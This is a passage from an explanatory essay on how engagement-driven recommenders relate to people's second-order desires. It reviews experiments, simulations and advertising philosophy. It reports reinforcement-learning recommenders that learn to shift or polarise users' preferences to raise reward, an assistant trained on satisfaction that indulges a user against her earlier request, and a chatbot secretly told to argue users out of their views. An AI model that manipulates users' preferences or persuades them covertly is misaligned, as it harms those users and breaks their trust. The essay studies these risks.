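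In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, others got the one they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. The system that targeted ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one that targeted actual preferences was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen to.

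| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
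| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company that tested these two systems by counting clicks would have kept the first, because people chose its articles more often. They also enjoyed those articles more, but thought the other system's articles had done them more good. When the researchers simulated the recommendations on the first group, the article chosen for ideals scored only about 4 points lower out of 100 than the other article on how much people actually wanted to read it, and about 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to.

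The effect might be smaller on an ordinary feed, since Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed. However, the researchers expect that companies with richer data could predict ideal preferences more accurately and produce larger effects. Each participant read only one article, so the study does not show whether anyone would stay with a service that kept recommending personal finance.

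The study also casts some doubt on the idea that a recommender cannot learn second-order desires from what people do. Both systems used the same ratings as inputs and differed only in what the researchers had trained them to predict. Once some people have said what they would ideally want, a model can estimate other people's ideals from their ratings without asking them. However, a log of clicks might hold less information about ideals than ratings do.

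For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and covered the page so that she could not see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. They then showed her both sets in random order and asked, among other things, whether she wanted to see tweets like each one.

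Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's decisions about whom to follow. This matters because critics of automated audits often reply that algorithms merely reflect preferences they have learned from users, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes in a later analysis of the same data.

Overall, people preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked, but only very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The ranking also picked tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the platform for longer.

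For most tweets, engagement was a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted, but it failed for political tweets, which provoke the most anger. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model better than the claim that behaviour always misleads. But participants reported what they wanted to see, and someone can want to see a furious thread and wish she didn't want to, so the survey may have missed some of the conflict that interests Brown. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study looked at each person's feed at only one point in time.

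Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that ranks short videos using survey answers as well as likes and watch time. Users rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to the survey question reproduced in PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that the usual signals identified what users wanted to see with a precision of 48.3%, against 63.2% for the survey-trained model. This means that about half the videos the older signals marked as matches were not what users wanted to see.

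Meta says the change also increased engagement, whereas Khambatta and colleagues got fewer clicks when they targeted ideals. The results may differ because the questions did. Nadia could truthfully give a burger video five out of five for matching her interests. A company can get much better at identifying people's interests without learning anything about which of them they would rather not have.

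Behaviour can also mislead a recommender when the platform itself caused that behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign and adjusted their feeds, and their engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. A learning recommender has no automatic way to exclude clicks caused by a discount, a banner or its own previous suggestion. The paper also concludes, more hopefully, that a well-designed campaign could uncover interests people already had, so the same rise in clicks could reflect either an existing interest or the platform's influence.

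### Desires that never form

All these studies compare behaviour with a view that someone holds, or at least gives when a researcher asks, but Nadia has no view about the milkshake that the app adds to her basket. Krook and Blockx (2023), in *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement*, argue from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts that recommenders may prevent second-order desires from forming. What engages a person differs from what she wants to want, and a system that runs on engagement may need only her "voyeuristic" attention, rather than active wanting. They warn that a system that bypasses her second-order desires in this way may come to control her more than she controls it. Brusseau (2025), in *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms*, similarly contrasts the pleasure of perfected convenience with freedom.

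One objection is that most small choices are unreflective and none the worse for it. People listen to whatever song comes on next and eat the nearest biscuit. If a missing second-order desire were enough for a violation of autonomy, leaving biscuits within someone's reach would violate their autonomy.

The reply defeats the argument in its simplest form. Nadia doesn't need a considered position on every milkshake. But the reply assumes that if the milkshakes began to matter to her, she would notice and form a view, and that this view would affect what she drank. An interface can weaken both assumptions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, playing the next video automatically increases moreishness even if the videos stay the same, because it gives system 2 fewer chances to take over. Missing one decision about whether to keep watching is trivial, but if a feed removes that decision every time,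 someone may never consider whether she likes spending her evenings this way.

People do sometimes delete apps and set limits on their phone use, as most participants in one experiment on screen time chose to do. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* warns against treating this as proof of freedom, since addicts also have moments when they flush the bottle or delete the dealer's number. It proposes asking whether a person's higher-order view can reliably govern what she does, or only interrupt it now and then. By that standard, a habit she has never reflected on is harmless if any view she formed about it would govern it. Once Nadia had decided against the milkshake and removed it from her basket, she would have little to complain about if it stayed out, but more if the app put it back every evening.

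Recommenders can also prompt the reflection that Krook and Blockx fear they prevent. Brown recounts how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The suggestions led her to question her sexuality, though they did not settle the question for her. So whether a recommender helps or hinders users in forming second-order desires seems to depend on what it suggests and whether they stop to wonder why.

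No experiment described above measures how often this hindering happens. Khambatta and Milli could not have detected it, because they asked people for their views, and some may have formed a view only when asked. Brown cites psychological research suggesting that people construct some preferences when asked about them. The argument is plausible for feeds that leave few pauses, but so far it rests on an account of how such feeds work, not on observed cases.

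### When to believe the behaviour

If asking a question can create a preference, then people's answers may be unreliable too. People may say they want documentaries because it sounds better, or because they sincerely imagine becoming someone who watches them, though they never will. On this view, Nadia's fifty burgers show what she really wants, and she only claims to want the lentil stew.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that stated ideals are mostly for show. Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they felt better off after reading the articles chosen for their ideals but enjoyed them less. People who wanted to look high-minded could easily have claimed to enjoy them as well. Milli and colleagues' participants did not seem to be trying to look good either. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets each person had rated highest, it was less angry and less partisan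 than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People trying to impress the researchers would surely have given higher ratings to tweets from the other side.

That finding is also a reason not to assume that stated preferences are wise. They were a better guide to what people wanted to see, but many people wanted to see views they agreed with. (The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.) A second-order desire can be someone's own without being admirable, but a platform that follows stated preferences shouldn't expect them always to improve its users.

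Wishful thinking is harder to rule out. Nadia may sincerely want to look forward to lentils and be wrong about how she would feel after a month of them. If she orders the stew, leaves half of it and makes toast, she learns something about her ideal from her own behaviour that no survey would have shown her. She might then drop the ideal, or keep it and try a better recipe. Trying something can also support an ideal. Khambatta and colleagues found that among people who would not have chosen their article, those who had read one matched to their ideals were more likely to say they would read similar articles in future.

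Acting on behaviour can also do people a lot of good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over showing everyone the same bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. The gains were measured as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what she pays. Economists usually estimate that worth from people's choices, so the result depends on the assumption that those choices reflect what buyers want. That assumption is reasonable when someone is choosing a kettle, but weaker when she is buying something she has resolved to stop buying.

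Even when behaviour reveals something about a person, the recommendations built on it may mislead her. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she must behave like a conservative, so she starts to avoid her conservative relatives. But she doesn't know why the platform chose those posts, and it may have done so because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

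Some behaviour expresses a considered view, so the contrast between words and behaviour is too simple. Milli and colleagues treated the accounts people follow as their deliberate choices, though they noted that the ranking influences those choices over time. People also have to decide to hide a post, cancel a subscription or search for something by name, whereas lingering on a video requires no decision. If Nadia scrolls past two screens of burgers at half past eight to find and order the stew, that order is better evidence of what she wants to want than a dozen burgers she bought with a single tap each. A system that counts every order equally will give the stew no more weight than any one of the burgers.

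## How learned suggestions can change what people want

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users have fixed tastes, which a platform can misread but not change. Real tastes depend partly on what people have already seen, heard and eaten, and a recommender influences all of these. When recommendations change what a user wants, the change is called a preference shift. Some shifts are welcome, as when a listener comes to love a composer she would never have looked for. But a system may get more engagement by changing what a person wants than by satisfying the wants she already had.

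### The incentive to change the user

Suppose a recommender makes one suggestion in each of ten rounds. Let θ₁ stand for the user's state in the first round, meaning whatever affects her response, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. Let a₁ be the suggestion she sees, and R(θ₁, a₁) the average engagement that this suggestion brings from someone in that state. Her state in the second round, θ₂, depends on both θ₁ and a₁, and so on. The system's task is to choose the ten suggestions that maximise

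R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ₁₀, a₁₀)

Each suggestion affects this total in two ways. The user responds to it immediately, and it helps determine the user's state when they see each later suggestion. A system that looks one step ahead counts only the immediate response, while a system that plans counts both effects. The number of rounds a system counts is called its horizon.

Omar has just joined Nadia's meal app. He accepts 50% of salad suggestions and 40% of burger suggestions. But a single burger suggestion gives him a taste for burgers, and from then on he accepts 80% of burger suggestions.

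| Expected orders | Salads throughout | Burgers throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Each of rounds 2 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.0 | 7.6 |

A one-step system compares 0.5 expected orders for a salad with 0.4 for a burger and suggests the salad. This doesn't change Omar's tastes, so the system makes the same comparison and suggests a salad in every round. A planning system suggests burgers from the start because it gives up 0.1 expected orders in the first round but gains 0.3 in each of the other nine. Its objective includes only orders. Changing Omar's tastes is a way to get more of them, and no programmer had to think of it.

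Few people change as abruptly as Omar. If each burger suggestion raised his rate by only 0.05, up to the same ceiling of 0.8, ten rounds of burgers would still bring 6.2 orders. But a system with a horizon of four rounds would keep suggesting salads, because they would bring 2.0 orders in that time and burgers only 1.9. Over five rounds, both would bring the same number of orders, and over six or more, burgers would bring more.

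Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They define influence as making someone's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every strategy that maximises it has this effect. Their theorem covers simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and a particular action permanently switches her from one to the other. If the system can get more reward per round in the long run after the switch than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon creates an incentive to cause the switch. Omar's case fits the theorem because 0.8 is greater than 0.5.

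The theorem does not cover whether the person minds being influenced. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100, so by the third round the system's total is positive. Most readers will feel that something is wrong here, but the numbers would be the same if the system offered piano lessons to someone who hated the first and loved the rest. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable.

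A long horizon can also be better for the user. Clickbait gets people to click today but reduces their trust later, so a one-step system will serve it, while a planning system may learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A one-step system can also change people, but by accident. Suppose that, like Nadia's learner, it picks between the two dishes at random in 10% of rounds. It then has a 40% chance of suggesting at least one burger to Omar in ten rounds. Once it has learned his new acceptance rate, it will also switch to burgers. The planning system suggests the first burger because of its effect on Omar, whereas the one-step system would have suggested it regardless of that effect.

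### When approval shifts as well

Suppose Omar joined the app to eat better, and wants to want salads. The app's burger suggestions might not change that second-order desire. Or the app might try out captions, keep whichever sell the most, and end up with ones that persuade him his resolution was a passing fad.

| Expected orders over ten rounds | Salads | Burgers, his view unchanged | Burgers, his view changed |
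|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 5.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Orders of a kind he endorsed when he joined | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders of a kind he endorses at the end | 5.0 | 0 | 7.6 |

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) distinguishes a "guilty pleasure" from a "righteous pleasure". Burgers are a guilty pleasure if Omar likes them but wishes he didn't, and a righteous pleasure if he likes them and is happy to. A satisfaction survey sent after the tenth round would reveal the guilty pleasure, but the righteous pleasure would count as a success, and a bigger one than the salads.

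A company that stopped counting orders and started maximising survey scores would therefore have reason to avoid the middle column and aim for the last one. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore goes along with her eating fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

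Judging every outcome by the wishes a person started with has the opposite fault. This standard would hold Omar to his resolution even if he had dropped it for excellent reasons, and Carroll and colleagues show that it can give a system an incentive to keep someone's preferences from changing. Readers cannot tell from the table whether Omar's later approval makes the change legitimate, because that is a moral question.

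### What the simulations found

Engineers usually build recommenders that plan ahead with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its strategy to increase the total. Two groups of researchers tested whether such software would learn to shift users' preferences to increase its reward if it could.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations to each of five users from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Drawing on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, they added a rule that showing partisan users an item from the other side made them more likely to click on their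 own side's items afterwards, up to a ceiling of 75%. The software received only running counts of what it had recommended from each source and how often the user had clicked, with no information about this rule or anyone's opinions.

The software learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-leaning users centrist and left-wing items, which revealed what type of user each one was. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing items, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it showed them left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It used the same strategy on right-leaning users, with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist, whom no source could polarise, what he liked. The same phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

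The polarising strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude one that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the best-performing source. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the software learned the polarising strategy every time they retrained it, even though a harmless one did about as well. The small difference also suggests that a company in this position could give up the polarising strategy and lose little.

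In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting close to 130°. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, which made them easier to please. Users also tended to move towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, an assumption adapted from a theory in economics. The researchers trained a one-step recommender and a planning recommender, ran each for ten steps, and scored the results in three ways.

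| Total engagement, judged by | One-step system | Planning system |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

On the ordinary measure, the first row, the planning system did 31% better. By the standards its users began with, what it showed them was slightly worse than worthless. It had driven them into one small region of the circle. The one-step system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. (A version trained with a penalty for such shifts avoided most of the damage at some cost in engagement.)

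Both teams built into their simulations the weakness that their software then exploited. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The simulations show that when shifting users' preferences would raise a system's score, ordinary learning methods will discover this without being told. They don't show whether real people have such weaknesses, or how strong those weaknesses are.

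More recent models make the simulated people less passive. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, an opinion is a number from −1 to 1. Ignoring friends' influence, each click makes the user's new opinion a weighted average of her original opinion, her current one and the content. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, someone who starts at 0 and clicks on everything in a feed whose content is all at 1 ends up at about 0.29. A "reactive" user lowers her probability of clicking whenever her opinion has drifted further than she is willing to accept. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the feed and her friends are far enough from her original opinion, her clicking eventually falls to zero, and so does the feed's direct influence. The feed still influences her indirectly through friends who keep clicking. The platform, which is rewarded for clicks,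 does better with passive users.

This defence works because the reactive user always measures how far she has drifted from where she began. Omar could protect himself this way only while he still remembered and cared about the resolution he arrived with.

Researchers have also begun to simulate users with language models instead of formulas. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *PsyBer-Agent* that these simulated users generally respond realistically in the short term but fail to capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. A company that tested a new recommender on them could therefore miss the effect that concerns Omar. Zhang and colleagues built a simulator that gives each user three internal states that change over time, and they calibrated its behaviour against records of real use. It came closer to real behaviour than simulators that relied on prompts alone. But the states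 are constructs of the model, and matching what people clicked on does not show that the states correspond to what people wanted.

### Which systems plan ahead

The common ranking formula that Thorburn and colleagues describe predicts how a user will respond to an item. Meta's survey-trained model for Reels predicts what the user would say about a video. Neither estimates how the item might change the user. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally worked one step at a time like this, but that companies were increasingly using reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They named YouTube and Meta among the leaders and said the method had significantly improved real-world performance.

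Kasirzadeh and Evans also say that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems. The two Facebook papers they cite describe a general-purpose platform for reinforcement learning and a method for controlling how often to deliver a product, which are quite different from planning what appears in a feed. Outsiders cannot tell how much of any current feed comes from a planning system, or how far ahead that system plans.

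A company can also get the effects of a system that plans ahead without building one. Suppose its engineers write ten one-step rankers, which consider only a user's next response. They try each on a different group of users for three months and keep the one whose users spend the most time in the app. This method tends to select rankers that happen to make people easier to engage. Platforms in effect do the same when they let software choose their ranking weights by a similarly broad measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted.

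Such tests can also give wrong results. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that in a typical test a few users get the new ranker while everyone else stays on the old one. The old system still produces most of the behaviour that trains future models and most of the incentives for content creators. The measured effect can therefore differ from the effect of giving everyone the new ranker, and a slow change in what a whole population wants would be easy to miss.

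### Changes in what people choose

Experiments on real people clearly show that recommendations affect choices, but a person's choice can change without a change in what they want. If the app moves the stew to the top of Nadia's screen and she orders it, she may have already wanted it.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million Netflix users each. Netflix recommended some categories of title, such as series or unscripted shows, more often and others less often. Experiments like this measure how viewing shifts between categories when their prominence changes, but not whether someone who watched a boosted series now likes series more than before.

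Experiments with altered ratings come closer to measuring desire. In a 2013 study of anchoring by Adomavicius and colleagues, cited by Carroll and colleagues, people who saw an artificially high predicted rating tended to rate the item higher themselves. The prediction seems to have affected either how much they liked the item or how much they said they liked it.

Making a choice can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If so, a recommender that influences choices will also influence some desires, and it will affect a newcomer like Omar more than Nadia, who has been arguing with herself about burgers for a year.

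*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies a temporary campaign of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for users in the treatment group. During the week of the campaign, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

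The paper's explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest, until the campaign forced it to show more.

That is plausible, and the researchers support it with evidence on how recommendations changed and how the effect differed between users who had previously seen more or less of this content. Still, Omar's orders after the first burger would look the same whether the burger changed his taste or he had always loved burgers and the app's estimate of 0.4 was wrong. The continued late-night use is also weak evidence that the people had changed, because their feeds had changed too. To tell a discovered taste from a new one, researchers would need to know from some source other than the feed how much people liked celebrity videos before the campaign. They would need to ask separately whether anyone wanted to be watching celebrities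 at three in the morning.

### Changes in political opinions

Many of the largest experiments on feeds have measured political opinions. These are partly beliefs and partly desires, since someone who supports a policy usually wants it to happen.

*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, summarises two experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them less reshared content. Neither made people's political attitudes less polarised. However, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that everyone else stayed on the unmodified algorithm. Participants who switched to a chronological feed, for example, still saw posts that their friends had found through algorithmic recommendations and shared. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when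 one person's feed changes than when everyone's does.

According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users to either a chronological feed or a feed of posts chosen by X for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the one chosen by X became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

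The two directions differ because of the accounts people followed. The platform's selection favoured conservative content and political activists, and people who saw it began to follow some of those activists. They kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. A recommendation can thus have a lasting effect because someone followed an account it showed her, even if her underlying values haven't changed.

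Other experiments also find modest effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports on a field experiment with a young, liberal-leaning sample during the 2024 US elections. Following progressive-minded creators made participants modestly more liberal, while spending more time on social media made them somewhat more conservative. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking feeds, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 people. Its main finding is that ranking can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. None of these experiments compared a system that plans with one that doesn't, so they cannot show whether the incentive in Omar's example operates on real feeds.

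### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can argue with a person as well as choose what she sees, which might make it better than a feed at changing minds. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

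One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

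| Effect on opinion | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points of support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the researchers' main measure, which combined three questions, and was not distinguishable from zero on the simple for-or-against measure in the last row.

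Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen one connected with jobs and money and, after five weeks, added economic news and conversation starters to encourage such talk. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject. But even among people whom the chatbot did reach, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may have little effect. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

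The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test with the same participants, a chatbot that gave a favourable view of social media had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations, which fell to 0.101 three weeks later.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they had not used it any less during the eight weeks, so a company that tracked only usage would have missed these reactions.

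Velez and colleagues' result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily and secretly talk people out of their political views. It is weaker evidence about recommenders that learn. First, the covert instruction was fixed in advance. The chatbot adapted its wording to the conversation, but nothing in the experiment recorded which arguments moved which people and reused them. Second, a chatbot has to wait for a relevant moment, whereas a recommender makes a suggestion every time someone opens the app. Still, the example of Omar simply assumes that his taste for burgers changed, and the experiment shows that eight weeks of repeated influence on real people can achieve very little.

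### Second-order desires are mostly unmeasured

In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) surveyed research on targeted advertising, digital nudges and recommenders. They found that results were mixed and depended heavily on context, and that the research relied on indirect measures such as clicks, time spent looking at an advertisement, and stated intention to buy. They add that effectiveness is often the wrong thing to measure, because whether an influence achieves its purpose doesn't determine whether it does harm.

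The experiments above measured more than clicks, but none reports whether people's second-order desires changed, such as by coming to approve of wanting something they had previously wished not to want. Netflix's experiment and the sleep campaign measured choices, while the studies of Facebook, X and the persuasive chatbot measured opinions. The anchoring study measured liking, which is close to a first-order desire. Khambatta and colleagues asked about ideal preferences but did not test whether months of recommendations would change them.

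Second-order desires may be harder to change than ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin describe them as more stable, and suggest that a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. Kanwal and Tran similarly place the question of which motives should govern one's actions among longer-term commitments, which persist from one situation to the next. If this is right, a persuasive feed will usually produce a guilty pleasure, and people will be able to report the conflict between what they want and what they want to want when asked.

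What people want to want is only relatively stable, though, and might not stay that way if a system had an incentive to change it. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender required to respect what people want to want could try to change that instead. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

To find out, researchers could ask people what they want to want before they start using an app, then randomly assign them to a learning recommender or a fixed one. They could ask again some months later, preferably after people had gone a few weeks without either. That would separate people who had acquired a new craving from people who had also come to approve of it. The first round of questions might affect the result. Omar might hold on to his resolution because a researcher had made him say it aloud, so the study would also need a group that answers questions only at the end.

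## When influence counts as undue

A study like that could show that an app had changed what Omar approves of, but not whether the app had wronged him. Undue influence is wrongful because of how it works on a person, not how well it works. In the chatbot experiment, one open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion, yet most people would probably object more to the covert kind. Philosophers and legislators have proposed several tests for telling undue influence from ordinary influence. Many of the arguments go back to a dispute about advertising in the 1980s.

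### The advertising dispute

*Advertising and Behavior Control* (Arrington, 1982) defended advertisers against the charge that they manufacture people's desires. Arrington began with the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people acquire their love of music, art and learning from the culture around them. If an outside cause were enough to make a desire foreign, only physical desires, such as those for food, shelter and sex, would be people's own. Arrington had not always liked Burgundy or the music of Erik Satie, but when he came to like them, the desires were his.

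Arrington then uses Frankfurt's account to test whether a desire is a person's own. Suppose a television advertisement for hair dye gives a man a sudden wish to look young. The wish is his own if he also has a second-order desire to keep it and satisfy it. A kleptomaniac who seeks treatment for his urge to steal has no such second-order desire. Arrington admits that some induced desires fail the test. He disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose name constant advertising has fixed in his mind, and he accepts that acting on such a desire violates his autonomy. But he thinks these cases are exceptional, because he fully accepts most of the desires that advertising gives him. As evidence, he points out that he often buys the same product again "without regret or remorse".

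Arrington's test explains why Nadia has a complaint about the burgers she wishes she did not want. His evidence is weaker than the test, though, because her repeat orders do not show how she felt about them.

Arrington uses "undue influence" for a narrower case. He blames television for his urge to own a Mazda sports car. If he bought one knowing that he could pay for it only by cutting his family's food to a dangerous level, he would count as the victim of a compulsion. If he resists the urge, or can afford the car, Mazda has not unduly influenced him. This rule seems too broad. Nadia knows a good reason to order the stew, so the rule implies that she acts compulsively whenever she orders a burger instead, even though she manages to order the stew on other evenings. It treats ordinary weakness of will, where someone could have resisted and didn't, as compulsion.

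His account of control is too narrow. He argues that you control someone only if you intend her to act in a certain way, your intention brings the act about, and you intend to secure every condition the act requires. Advertisers usually rely on desires their customers already have, such as the wish to look young, so they influence people without controlling them.

Crisp replied in 1987 in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*. According to Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation*, a later attempt to refine the case against advertising, Crisp imagined an evil genius who makes someone dance a jig by mind control that works through a desire the victim already had. The genius plainly manipulated the dancer, even though he did not supply every condition for the dance. For the same reason, the fact that a meal app's users were already hungry does not show that the app didn't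 manipulate them.

Crisp's main objection to the endorsement test is that people have more than one second-order desire. Someone might approve of wanting a Coca-Cola, but Crisp thought that many people also have a strong second-order desire not to be secretly manipulated without a good reason. A desire that an advertiser produces through such manipulation will always conflict with that second-order desire. Crisp also argued that such advertising prevents people from deciding. If a drink appeals to someone because of an unconscious association with youth, she cannot weigh that association against her other reasons.

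This reply protects some people whom the endorsement test does not. Nadia might be content to want burgers and still object if she learned that the app had found the hour when she was least able to refuse one. But her desire not to be manipulated seems to be about what other people do, not about her own desires. Crisp could restate it as a desire not to be moved by desires that manipulation produced. Even then, the conflict exists only for people who have this desire. The exception for good reasons, which Crisp illustrates with a theatregoer who is happy for a skilled actor to play on her emotions, also requires an account of what a good reason is.

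In *Advertising and the Social Conditions of Autonomy* (1989), Richard Lippke questioned whether endorsing a desire shows that it is autonomous. As Aylsworth summarises the argument, advertisers sell a way of life along with their goods, and encourage an "uncritical acceptance of the consumer lifestyle as a whole". A person who has absorbed that outlook will naturally approve of wanting the next product, but her approval shows little because the advertisers helped to supply the standard she judges by. Nadia's year of captions and badges works in the same way on a smaller scale.

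This argument is hard to limit, because outside influences shape everyone's standards. Aylsworth recounts a dispute over Andrew Sneddon's claim that advertising damages people's ability to question their whole idea of a good life. Anne Cunningham objected that, by this standard, only the few people who actively reflect on life's deepest questions would be autonomous, and a committed Catholic would not be, because she has little reason to look for values outside her faith. Aylsworth thinks this objection may be unfair to Sneddon, since autonomy might require only the capacity to question one's outlook, and the relevant question is whether the Catholic came to her faith autonomously.

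### The regress objection

The same difficulty arises in hierarchical accounts, which explain autonomy by levels of desire. On these accounts, Nadia's desire for the stew is her own because she approves of it at the second level. But her approval is also a desire, or something very like one, so what makes the approval her own? If a third-order desire does, the same question applies to that desire, and so on without end. If the series stops at the second level, defenders of these accounts must explain why second-level desires need no approval when first-level desires do.

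Frankfurt's answer is that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level. This fits how people decide things, since they don't consult a fourth-order desire before ordering lentils. However, an app could help produce the commitment too. After the year of badges, Nadia has no doubts left about burgers, and on Frankfurt's answer her lack of doubt settles the matter even if the app helped produce it.

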